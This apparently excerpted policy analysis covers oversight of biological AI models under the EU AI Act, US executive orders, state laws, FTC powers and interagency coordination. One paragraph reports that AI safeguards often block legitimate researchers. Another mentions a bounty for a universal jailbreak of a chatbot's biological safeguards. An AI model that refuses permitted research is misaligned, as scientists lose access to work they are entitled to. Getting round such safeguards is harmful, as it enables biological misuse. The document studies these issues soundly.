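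The two versions probably fall on opposite sides of the compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, but this seems to be a mistake. Biohub's model announcement, *ESM3*, gives a figure of just over 10²⁴ alongside the largest version's 98 billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the open version, with one-seventieth of the parameters, would have needed about 1.5 × 10²² operations on the same data. This is well below the final threshold of 10²³, though above the 10²² in the working paper.

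The dispute over the largest version of ESM3 is about whether it can "generate language", as the guidelines require. Hopkins argues that it already does because it reads and writes sequences of amino acids, whose combinations carry meaning much as words do. The guidelines do not specify that the language must be human, and they mention "natural language" only in a non-exhaustive list of examples.

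This reading is clever but strained. The Commission explained that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output confers such a wide range of capabilities. It gives models for playing chess and for modeling weather or physical systems as examples that do not qualify as general-purpose. Even a model that generates speech does not qualify if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as producing song lyrics. A court would probably find it odd to count protein sequences as language when generating actual speech is not always enough to make a model general-purpose.

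Hopkins's other argument is stronger. The guidelines allow a model that fails the usual test to qualify "exceptionally" if it shows significant generality and performs many distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures, find sequences that fit a given structure and label proteins by function. Other programs can use its output for screening or further design. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that open the Act, also suggests that models with at least a billion parameters that were trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data should count as general, and even the open version of ESM3 has that many parameters.

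But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether tasks within one science can count as a wide range. The annex's reference to biological sequences supports Hopkins's argument less than it first appears to, because lawmakers may have been thinking of a general-purpose model that also handles DNA. Qureshi and colleagues would like the Act to cover ESM3, but conclude that the model does not appear to be meaningfully regulated at present.

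They also argue that ESM3 is dangerous enough to deserve regulation. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that access to the model could make four of them easier. As they acknowledge, these are their own judgments based on the model's documentation, and nobody tested them experimentally. They also cite Peppin et al. (2025), who consider today's biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. According to the open version's model card, EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from its training set, along with some proteins from organisms on the Agriculture Department's select agent list. ESM3 is therefore more useful for testing the Act's definitions than as an example of a proven threat.

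### Three ways to bring biological models in

Hopkins wants the AI Office to issue new guidance that either confirms that biological sequences are a language or sets criteria for generality within biology. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designating ESM3 itself as a general-purpose model with systemic risk and revising the guidelines soon afterward. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.

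| Route | Kind of extension | Largest ESM3 | Open ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance that sequences are language | Existing powers | Documentation duties | Probably nothing, because it used too little compute |
| Guidance on generality within biology | Existing powers | Documentation duties | Possibly documentation duties |
| Designating ESM3 | Existing powers | Safety duties | Safety duties, if designated too |
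| Amending the Act | Statute | Safety duties, if designated | Safety duties, if designated |

New guidance would be quick because the Commission can change it alone, and Orrick expected it to evolve with the technology. Hopkins prefers guidance because developers would know their legal position before releasing a model. If the Office judged each model separately, it might treat similar models differently and never learn of others.

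But guidance would do less than its supporters want. ESM3's largest version used about a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the Office declared ESM3 general-purpose, the developer would have to produce documentation but would not automatically have to reduce any biological risk. That duty would still depend on a finding that ESM3 has high-impact capabilities, so the Office would be back to judging one model at a time. New guidance and designation work best together, as Qureshi and colleagues recommend.

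Designation is also legally weak because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, and it is hard to compare a protein-design model with a chatbot. The Commission could rely on the model's impact instead, but it would need more evidence than the subjective rating of seven steps. The developer could challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. The Commission would then have to defend both its broad reading of "general-purpose" and its finding of risk.

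Amending the Act would remove the first of these difficulties but not the second, and it would take years. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the purpose as simplifying the rules and reducing overlaps, and the changes postponed duties on high-risk systems. A proposal to widen the Act would go against that trend.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on ESM3 or any other biological model by early December 2026, but the Commission is studying the subject. In August its Joint Research Centre published *Biological AI models* (2026), which draws on a dataset of 480 such models and identifies policy questions for the EU. The Act may also apply to some biological models indirectly. If a general-purpose model can run a protein design program as a tool, a developer that must assess the general-purpose model's biological risks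 should arguably assess what the two can do together. The developer of the protein design program would still have no obligations under the Act.

### What a compute threshold misses

Regulators like compute thresholds because developers can measure compute before releasing a model, and often before training it. For large language models, more compute has also tended to improve ability across many subjects. Biological models fit this pattern less well. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, found training compute ranging from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations among the few with an estimate. The survey concludes that the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

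A compute threshold like the EU's tends to cover broad biological models and miss narrow ones. Epoch AI found that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as more specialized biological models. Suppose one laboratory trains a large protein model on all the data in public databases, and another trains a much smaller model on unpublished measurements of how mutations affect the spread of one virus. The large model might be the only one to cross the threshold, even though the small one could be more useful to someone who wanted to make that virus more dangerous.

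Lowering the compute threshold would help only up to a point. With a threshold of 10²² and no language requirement, the EU's test would probably have covered the open ESM3. A threshold low enough to cover the small virus model would also cover many harmless tools. Compute works better as a first filter, after which officials examine a model's training data and capabilities. The EU's annex already allows for this, since it lists data quality and benchmark results alongside compute, but it applies only to models that have passed the generality test.

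### Safeguards and open weights

Epoch AI's survey also provides the best figures on what developers of biological models do voluntarily. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the survey, which covers models released since September 2024 and includes large language models from the leading companies for comparison.

| Share of models | Percent |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2 |
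| Any documented safeguard, leading language models | 95 |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4 |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5 |
| Reported test for dangerous abilities | 2.3 |
| Open weights | 23 |
| Available only through a developer's interface | 3.8 |

The 1.4% with documented safeguards is roughly 17 of nearly 1,200 biological models. Many of these tools design ordinary drugs or enzymes and may not need a safeguard, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. It may also be slightly too low, because Epoch AI used language models to extract information from the papers and then checked by hand every safeguard the software identified. This removed false reports but did not find safeguards the software had missed. The documented safeguards may not be effective, since Epoch AI did not test any of them.

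The survey also shows why rules written for chatbots transfer badly to biological models. Nearly all the leading language models with safeguards filter requests or answers while the model is running, but only 6% of the biological models with safeguards do. About two-thirds of those biological models were trained further to make them safer, and about a third were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences. Both methods affect the weights before release, which makes sense for a developer who plans to publish them.

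The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this has little effect once the weights are public. Other researchers routinely fine-tune open models, or train them further on new data. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models in its survey, about one in five, were fine-tuned from an existing model, and 58 of those were based on the ESM-2 family of protein models.

The law could put duties on whoever modifies a model. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new developer, but normally only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Restoring an ability that the developer left out can take far less compute. A lower threshold would cover hundreds of academic groups that adapt open models for harmless purposes, and it still wouldn't help regulators find a person working privately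 at home.

The best time to regulate an open model is before its release, when the developer can still test it, remove data or decide to keep the weights private. Hopkins similarly argues in *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models* that rules for biological models may need to apply earlier in a model's life than rules for language models. The AI Act's safety duties could in principle apply early enough, since developers must meet them before putting a model on the market. In practice, they apply only if the Commission has already classified the model, and a model released as a free download may be widely copied before officials review it.

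### Voluntary tests and state laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the federal government asks developers for voluntary access to their models.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. Agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order does not set a similar test for biology, so a model could be exceptionally good at designing viruses and still fall outside the order because it cannot break into computers. The president could close this trigger gap by adding a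 few words to the order.

Those words would still not create a duty. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The public also can't tell how well the arrangement works. The White House completed the review framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies need not publish the results or reveal whether they took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model.

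Under a separate set of agreements, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models from major developers for risks that include biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. This gives CAISI better evidence than an outsider could get. But a company can decline to take part, and CAISI cannot stop a release if the results are bad. The agreements are also with companies that make general-purpose models, so they do little about academic protein models.

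California is one of two states that have gone further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from their most powerful models. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

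New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state requires a license or limits how much biological risk a model may pose. Developers write their own standards, and the state can penalize them for violations. This makes voluntary promises binding, much as funding agencies do when they turn a guideline into a grant term. Unlike grant terms, the state laws apply whether or not a company takes public money.

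Biological models fall well outside these laws. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the number used to train the largest version of ESM3. It also covers only models trained on broad data and designed for generality, so the European argument about proteins would arise there too if the threshold were lower. Most academic developers also have far less than $500 million in revenue. Congress could override both laws, as the White House has urged it to do with state rules on AI development.

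### Consumer protection as a safety law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has meanwhile begun using a power it has held since 1938, to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The phrase is broad enough to cover products nobody had thought of then. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

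This is purely an extension under existing powers, because the FTC did not have to write a new rule. It also lets officials make a private company hand over its internal records, which most American biosecurity rules do not allow. If a developer told customers that it blocked dangerous biological requests on all its services, knowing that it did not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive without deciding how dangerous the model was.

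But this power depends on what a company has promised. A developer that publishes no safety policy has less to be deceptive about, so strict enforcement might encourage companies to promise less. California's law avoids this problem for the developers it covers by requiring them to publish a framework. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when there was no promise, but it has to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A biological attack would mostly injure people who had never used the model. Lawyers could argue that these people count as consumers, but the agency's case would be much less certain than an ordinary privacy or advertising case.

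Even a successful case would have limited results. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general law. It can order the company to change its practices, often with outside audits for many years, and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Such an order could be demanding, and Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But the order would bind only one company. The FTC also has no general authority over non-profit institutions, which include most of the universities that publish biological models. It is also not yet clear that the investigation will lead to a case, let alone one about biology.

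### Developers' own safeguards and a proposal for binding duties

For now, most protection against biological misuse of American models comes from the companies that make them. They use refusal training, classifiers and access checks, and they pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service describes an OpenAI competition with a reward of up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Such a competition can reveal faults that the company's staff missed, but the company sets the rules and decides what to fix.

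Interviews reported in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) suggest that safeguards also often block legitimate researchers who use AI agents to run biological software. A company that fears a disaster has good reason to refuse doubtful requests, and a scientist studying vaccines may ask much the same questions as someone with bad intentions. Trusted access programs are supposed to solve this by checking who the user is instead of guessing intent from the question. But they let companies decide which scientists may use the best tools, and scientists who are rejected have no public body to appeal to.

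In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments make some of these practices compulsory. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish what they found and answer to a government agency. The proposal covers four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems and automated research and development. A second part aims to help society withstand biological and cyber threats that developers fail to prevent.

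The proposal would create a new regime in the United States, but much of it would repeat what the EU's AI Act already requires of large developers. Anthropic's support deserves the same caution as large DNA suppliers' support for mandatory screening, because the company already tests its models, though this does not make the proposal wrong. The larger limitation for biology is that duties on "frontier developers" would probably miss the small groups that make specialized models.

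Extending the duties to those groups again raises Dean Ball's objection that model rules are hard to enforce. It also makes research harder. Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. A doctoral student who fine-tunes a protein model for one thesis chapter would struggle to write a risk assessment for each release, as a company with a safety department can. If every small model needed a review, many students would probably stop publishing their models, and other scientists could no longer check or reuse them.

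Hopkins replies that the AI Act limits this burden, because only the most powerful models face the strictest duties and models developed solely for scientific research are exempt. The exemption protects the student but leaves a gap, since a dangerous model works just as well for someone who downloads it whether it came from an academic laboratory or a company. A better exemption would depend on what the model can do. Most developers would then only have to answer a few questions about their training data and the model's purpose. Those who work with sensitive data on dangerous pathogens, or claim their models can predict traits such as transmissibility, would also need to run tests before publishing the weights.

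## Coordinating the agencies involved

Almost all the extensions described so far would leave each rule with the agency that already administers it. No new regulator would be needed, but the existing agencies would have to work together much more closely, because an AI-assisted project can fall under the jurisdiction of half a dozen agencies without any of them seeing more than one step.

### One enzyme from download to test

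Suppose a start-up with private investors wants an enzyme that removes sticky residue from recycled paper. Its two scientists download a protein model that a university group released openly, generate thousands of candidate sequences on their own computers and choose the best 40. They order the DNA and have the supplier ship it to a cloud laboratory. Robots there put the DNA into a harmless strain of bacteria, make the enzymes and test them on paper pulp, so the start-up never handles a living cell.

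| Step | Who does it | Federal agency that learns of it now | What a proposed extension would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | University group | None, unless the group volunteers | A grant condition or an EU-style law could require tests before release |
| Designing the enzyme | Start-up | None | Nothing |
| Making the DNA | Supplier | None, unless someone reports the order | S. 3741 would make every supplier screen |
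| Testing the enzyme | Cloud laboratory | None, on biosecurity grounds | A research law covering private work might require someone to assess the project |
| Selling the enzyme | Start-up | Usually the Environmental Protection Agency | Nothing |

The table includes the Environmental Protection Agency because the agency regulates some engineered microbes under the law on industrial chemicals. It normally requires 90 days' notice before a company uses one in commercial production. By then the enzyme might be a year old, and the agency would ask about risks to health and the environment, not about the AI model used to design the enzyme.

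Several other proposals would make no difference to this start-up. Limits on new pathogen data would not affect a model trained on public protein sequences, and export controls on model weights would not stop an American company from downloading an American model. GovAI's stop conditions would apply to the robots, but nothing in the experiment should trigger one. A pending Treasury rule does mention cloud laboratories. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* explains that it would restrict Americans' dealings with certain foreign companies that develop such infrastructure. Because the rule covers outbound investment, a start-up that only rents time on robots in the United States would have nothing to report.

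This lack of attention is fine for a paper-cleaning enzyme, but a dangerous project could take the same route without anyone seeing enough to recognize it. The model's developer sees a download at most. The supplier sees the sequences and the customer's name, and the cloud laboratory sees tubes of DNA and instructions.

A false alarm would test the system better. Suppose one of the 40 sequences resembles part of a bacterial toxin, which can happen innocently because some toxins are themselves enzymes. If the supplier is certified under the November screening policy, its screener reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier asks the start-up for an explanation. An FBI agent then has to decide whether the report matters. NIST knows why the sequence is on the list, the supplier knows the customer, and the university group knows what its model tends to produce. The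 cloud laboratory, which is about to put the DNA into bacteria, may never learn that the order was flagged.

S. 3741 would partly help with this. The Commerce Department would offer suppliers technical help with ambiguous results and create a confidential way to compare suspicious orders across suppliers, so that officials could notice someone dividing an order among several companies. Neither provision covers the cloud laboratory. A simple addition would be a note from the supplier on any DNA that had needed investigation, so that the recipient could ask about it. This would add little work, since most orders would never need a note.

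### What the agencies would have to share

The false alarm would be easier to resolve if everyone used the same definition of a dangerous sequence. The select agent rules list particular pathogens and toxins, while the July 2026 research policy covers experiments based on what they could do. Export controls use a separate list, and NIST is to maintain another for DNA orders. The Treasury is now proposing a further definition, covering export-controlled agents plus novel ones "capable of similar effects". American investors could therefore be barred from funding an AI-designed toxin whose maker doesn't have to register under the select agent program.

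Some of these differences in definition are sensible, since a criminal law must be clearer than a grant condition. But agencies could publish a guide showing how the definitions relate, so that a finding under one rule prompts a check under the others. They could do this without new legal powers.

Agencies also have to agree on who acts next. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports, for example, that border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it, and that lab-made genetic material in an unlabeled tube can look routine. Seizing the tube is of limited use unless a laboratory has agreed to test it and someone has agreed to act on the result. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, calls such arrangements "designated interfaces" and finds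 no existing instrument that provides them across research oversight, laboratory security, public health and emergency response.

The select agent program, which the Health and Agriculture departments run with the FBI's help, is a good example of coordination between agencies. A laboratory that holds an agent on both departments' lists can register with either. This works largely because statute and regulation specify who receives the form, who does the background check and who makes the decision. The program also deals with only a few hundred laboratories, far fewer than the customers who order DNA.

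Finally, agencies need people who understand both biology and AI, and someone with the authority to settle disagreements between agencies. The July policy does not change the select agent or export rules, so a project could pass the new research review and still need separate approval from the select agent program, or an export license before a foreign colleague could see the results. These decisions can reasonably differ, but if they conflict, the researcher has no single office to ask.

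### The arrangements now in place

The White House has given itself the role of coordinating the agencies on research that the July policy covers. It leads a group that aligns the agencies' plans for carrying out the policy, and it has "final clearance" of every plan. The White House science office is to convene a second group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. A third group is exploring what to do about privately funded research.

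| Body | Main task | Funding | Public results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House coordination group | Aligning plans for the July policy | None set aside in the policy | No cleared plans apparent |
| White House group on AI and biology | Monitoring | None set aside in the policy | None apparent |
| NIST | Standards and tests for DNA screening | Subject to available funds | New standards still to come |
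| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST | Testing AI models by agreement | Regular budget | More than 40 evaluations |
| FBI | Checking people with access to select agents; receiving reports of flagged DNA orders | Regular budget | Checks under way; new reporting system not yet in full force |
| Health and Agriculture departments | Select agents; conditions on research grants | Regular budgets | Select agent program running; new grant guidance apparently late |
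| Commerce Department's export bureau | Controls on goods, software and technology | Regular budget | Controls on some laboratory instruments and on remote access to chips |

White House clearance provides a way to settle disagreements between agencies. If NIH and the Agriculture Department interpret "substantial risk" differently, neither can overrule the other, but the White House can overrule both. The disadvantage is that every plan has to wait for the same small group of officials, and an agency cannot issue finished guidance until they approve it. This might explain why the guidance appears to be late, although no official seems to have given that reason.

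The group on AI and biology has a much weaker mandate. The policy does not name its members, set a deadline for its first meeting or require it to report to anyone. The group also cannot change a rule if it finds something worrying. The Congressional Research Service did not mention the group in its November overview of AI and biosecurity. The overview is short, so the group may have been active, but Congress has apparently not received much from it.

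NIST has the most work, and members of Congress want to give it more. One Senate bill would have it set standards for making biological datasets ready for AI, and another would give it more work on AI standards and evaluation. NIST and the export bureau are both in the Commerce Department, which should make it easier for them to share expertise. But the FBI is in the Justice Department, and NTI notes that NIST will have to standardize how suppliers report to federal authorities. NIST would therefore be shaping the work of FBI investigators, over whom it has no authority. That could go well if the FBI helps write the procedures.

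Two bills from September 2026 would bring in another agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA would oversee the protection of systems that hold genomic sequences, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These databases probably need defending against theft, and CISA knows how to do that. But the bills would not determine who may train a model on the data, so a developer could have to deal with CISA about security and another body about access.

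The bills' sponsors include the chair and two other members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. In April 2025, the commission recommended consolidating biosecurity work. Sponsoring the bills is compatible with that recommendation because the databases need protection now and a consolidated body doesn't exist yet. However, meeting immediate needs without a consolidated body is how responsibilities became scattered.

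Congress also gathers information one agency at a time. On September 9, two House Science Committee chairmen asked the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation to identify gaps in biotechnology security and any extra powers they need, according to Mondaq. The three agencies will know what their own grant holders do, but they are less likely to describe the paper enzyme's route because none of them funds any part of it.

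### A coordinating group, a lead agency or a single authority

The lightest way to coordinate agencies is a group in which they meet but keep their own powers. Australia has one, and its Department of Home Affairs has released heavily redacted notes of the meetings. Officials from the gene technology regulator and the industry, agriculture and foreign affairs departments, among others, compared what they knew about synthetic biology and heard about planned changes to the legal definition of a genetically modified organism. The industry department suggested a "single source of truth" document for start-ups, which often don't know which rules apply to them. The agriculture department pointed out that traditional DNA suppliers comply well with voluntary screening but that lower costs have brought new companies into the market.

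These exchanges are useful and cost very little. In the unredacted parts of the notes, agencies inform each other and agree to keep watching, but the group does not tell any member to change a rule. A redacted passage might show it doing so. A group like this suits a country whose agencies mostly agree and whose rules already apply to everyone. It helps less where the agencies lack a power they need, because meeting does not give them authority over private laboratories.

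In 2025 NTI recommended that Congress designate or create a lead agency to set best practices for biosecurity oversight and administer them across the federal government. Every agency that funds potentially dangerous research would also have to consider the risks before awarding a grant. With one set of practices, a university would no longer have to satisfy NIH and the Energy Department in different ways. But the recommendation applies to government-funded research, so it would not affect the enzyme start-up.

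NTI also wanted Congress to create a national agency for biotechnology governance, which would close gaps in oversight and work with CAISI on AI. CAISI would get at least $8 million a year for standards and related work on AI and biology. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $8 million would pay for about 32 people, or fewer once CAISI had bought computing time. That is modest for a group that has to keep up with several of the world's richest companies. NTI's other, larger funding proposal would reserve 1% to 2% of federal biotechnology investment for safety and security, or $150 million to $300 million over five years if Congress spends the $15 billion that the biotechnology commission recommended.

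*Transforming American Biosecurity*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization, makes the most forceful case for consolidation. It argues that each agency notices only the problems its own tools can solve. The export bureau looks for things it can put under export control, and scientists who use no select agent may assume that their work raises no security concern. If this is right, better meetings between agencies will not help much, because each agency will still miss the problems its tools cannot solve.

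FAS therefore sets out seven requirements for a new body. It should identify a danger before choosing a tool, and draw on several sectors so that none dominates its judgment. Its jurisdiction should include private research, cloud laboratories and AI-enabled design. It should be able to invent new kinds of rules, test them before full use, see them through to implementation and revise them regularly, as software companies do with their products. FAS does not specify where in government the body would sit, so the body could have "consolidated" authority without absorbing every existing program.

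The point about blind spots is persuasive, and the enzyme example supports it. The claim about speed is less convincing. FAS says such a body would have had DNA screening in place within 18 months instead of two decades, because leaders would have had one organization to give the job to. But much of the delay came from the lack of a statute and from changes of administration, which could slow a new agency too.

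Past reorganizations are also a reason for caution. The Department of Homeland Security combined all or part of 22 agencies in 2003, and government auditors kept aspects of its management on their high-risk list for two decades. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. NTI wants its proposed agency to be an "innovation hub" as well as a source of policy, so Congress would have to consider that conflict from the start.

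A single authority might also hear less from industry. The Australian officials noted that companies may avoid talking to government if they expect regulation to follow. A cloud laboratory that has had a near miss might report it to a body that only collects lessons, but not to one that can also fine it. FAS partly anticipates this with a no-fault system for reporting suspicious orders. Consolidation would work better if the staff who received such reports were separate from those who imposed penalties.

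China has a single broad biosecurity statute, but its agencies still need to coordinate. The Biosecurity Law covers infectious disease, biotechnology research, laboratories, genetic resources and biological weapons, regardless of who funds the work. Article 10 leaves the main decisions to the central national security leadership, and Article 11 sets up a coordination mechanism of military bodies and government departments, including those for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs. Departments must also send their biosecurity data to a shared national platform. The law keeps the ministries separate but gives them a common framework and a permanent office.

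American officials could copy the last two features without adopting a Chinese-style statute. But none of the law's ten chapters is about AI, and a legal duty to share data does not prove that ministries share it well. The Chinese government publishes little that would let outsiders judge how well they do.

### S. 3741's review and sandbox

S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the government study these choices before making one. Section 6 would give the director of the White House science office 90 days to list every federal biosecurity and biosafety power, find overlaps and gaps, and write a plan. The director would then have up to 90 more days to report to Congress and start carrying out the plan. In the report, the director would have to say which powers should be combined and whether that requires a new government body. FAS sees this as the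 first legislative step toward the single authority it wants, but the bill does not commit Congress to creating one.

Ninety days is very little time to review work that spans so many agencies, especially for an office that has missed longer deadlines. The bill doesn't mention artificial intelligence. The review must cover gaps that hinder the assessment of "emerging risks", so the director could include AI models, but could also meet the requirement by covering only laboratories and pathogen lists.

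Section 5 would create a "sandbox" at NIST, a controlled setting where agencies, companies and outside experts could try out security tools and forms of oversight. For example, NIST could have a supplier and a cloud laboratory exchange warnings about made-up orders and count the false alarms. It could also test whether companies can share such warnings without revealing their customers' trade secrets. Agencies would learn much more from these trials than from written comments on a draft rule.

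The two sections have conflicting timelines. The plan must take account of promising strategies from the sandbox, but NIST would have a year to set the sandbox up and would report on it annually. The director would have to start carrying out the plan after about six months, before the sandbox had produced anything. Congress could fix this by requiring a second version of the plan. FAS also considers it essential to protect participants who break an existing rule during a test, and the bill doesn't do this. Nor does it authorize any money for the review or the sandbox.

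The bill also does not settle how it overlaps with the November screening policy. Its regulations would replace earlier federal screening guidelines only if those were voluntary, and the November policy is mandatory for federal grant holders.

### Adding AI to existing reviews in Africa

African governments face the same coordination problem with fewer specialists. Masisi and colleagues looked for recurring gaps in the frameworks of four continental bodies, including the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and in selected national laws and strategies. They chose documents relevant to AI, biosafety, health security and laboratories. The national documents included AI strategies from Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, data protection laws, and biosafety laws from South Africa, Ghana and Ethiopia.

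None of the instruments explicitly requires scientists to disclose that they used AI to design a biological sequence or plan an experiment. The AI strategies deal with economic growth, fairness and privacy, and the biosafety laws apply once someone makes, moves or releases a modified organism. Nigeria comes closest to connecting the two. In 2019 it extended its biosafety agency's powers to gene editing and synthetic biology, but its national AI strategy has no provisions on AI-assisted pathogen design.

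Responsibility for handling incidents is also divided. If an intruder altered the design files in an automated laboratory, the laboratory might report a computer breach to one authority and a biological incident to another, and the two authorities might not share the reports. Many African institutions also rely on foreign cloud services and DNA suppliers. A scientist may design a sequence in one country, order the DNA from a second and test it in a third, where regulators know nothing about the earlier steps.

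Masisi and colleagues think governments should respond through "institutional integration" rather than "regulatory expansion". Under their proposal, biosafety committees would add a question about AI to their application forms, and funders would ask about possible misuse. A project that used AI to analyze a harmless organism would go ahead with little extra work, while one that combined a regulated pathogen with an advanced design tool would get a closer look. Each country would also appoint contact people for AI-assisted biology to connect the biosafety, research and digital authorities. Committees could revise their forms within their current mandates, and the contact people could start by telling each other about incidents.

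This is the least demanding way to extend oversight under existing powers, and it seems a sensible place to begin. But the paper is a review of documents, so it can establish that a law contains no disclosure requirement but not what happens in committee meetings, where an experienced reviewer may already ask about software, or where nobody may follow the written rules. The researchers picked the documents deliberately, so the sample does not represent all of Africa's more than 50 countries. They also didn't test the proposed questions on a working committee, so their claim that integration is more feasible than new regulation is a judgment, though a plausible one given how few inspectors these countries have.

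A draft policy may never be adopted. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after concerns about the integrity of the evidence behind it. A new question on a form helps only if the committee understands the answer, so Masisi and colleagues put training first in their plan. The enzyme start-up would still avoid the question in any country where private companies do not have to go before a committee.

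Zhang's national framework is more ambitious, with eleven components that countries would introduce in stages. Legal authority, institutional review and disease surveillance would come in the first year, and cybersecurity checks on laboratories only after three years. The order makes sense for a government with little money, since someone has to be in charge before agencies can coordinate. But Zhang classes the support for a national governance structure as "consensus-based", meaning that it rests on agreement among authoritative bodies rather than on measured effects. The same is true of most advice on coordination. Researchers have not compared similar countries with different designs to see how many warnings got through in each.

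### Coordination between countries

Shared standards for DNA screening are the most practical form of international coordination, because suppliers already sell across borders. Mehta and Hopkins recommend aligning American requirements with those of ISO, the international standards organization, and using access to the American market to spread them. This would not require a treaty. In Africa, where laboratories import most of their synthetic DNA, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science has started a regional group within its consortium on screening standards. With a common standard, African regulators could decide which foreign suppliers to accept without inspecting them.

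A voluntary standard binds nobody by itself, and ChinaTalk warns that buyers could route orders through more permissive countries. Two suppliers that follow the same standard still may not warn each other, so a company in Singapore may fill an order that a company in Ohio refused the day before. Passing on the warning would require governments to agree on what they can share about a customer who may have done nothing wrong.

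Cooperation on AI models has started separately. The Australian notes describe an international network of AI safety institutes, including those of the United States, Britain and Canada, that jointly tests openly released frontier models so that each country doesn't have to repeat the work. If the institutes also tested open protein models, a biosafety regulator in a small country could use the results when reviewing a project like the paper enzyme. The network does not regulate, though, and somebody would have to make sure the results reached the biosafety regulator.

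The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has much wider political reach. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. The ban therefore covers biological weapons designed with AI. But the treaty depends on each government to enforce the ban at home, and Zhang notes that it has no verification mechanism. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

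In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its national implementation. President Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance, but he gave few details. Verification would be difficult even with good software, because the ban depends on the purpose of the work. The same model, DNA order and robot could serve a vaccine program or a weapons program, and an inspector would have to work out which. The Convention does not specifically address design files or model weights, and its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a clarification.
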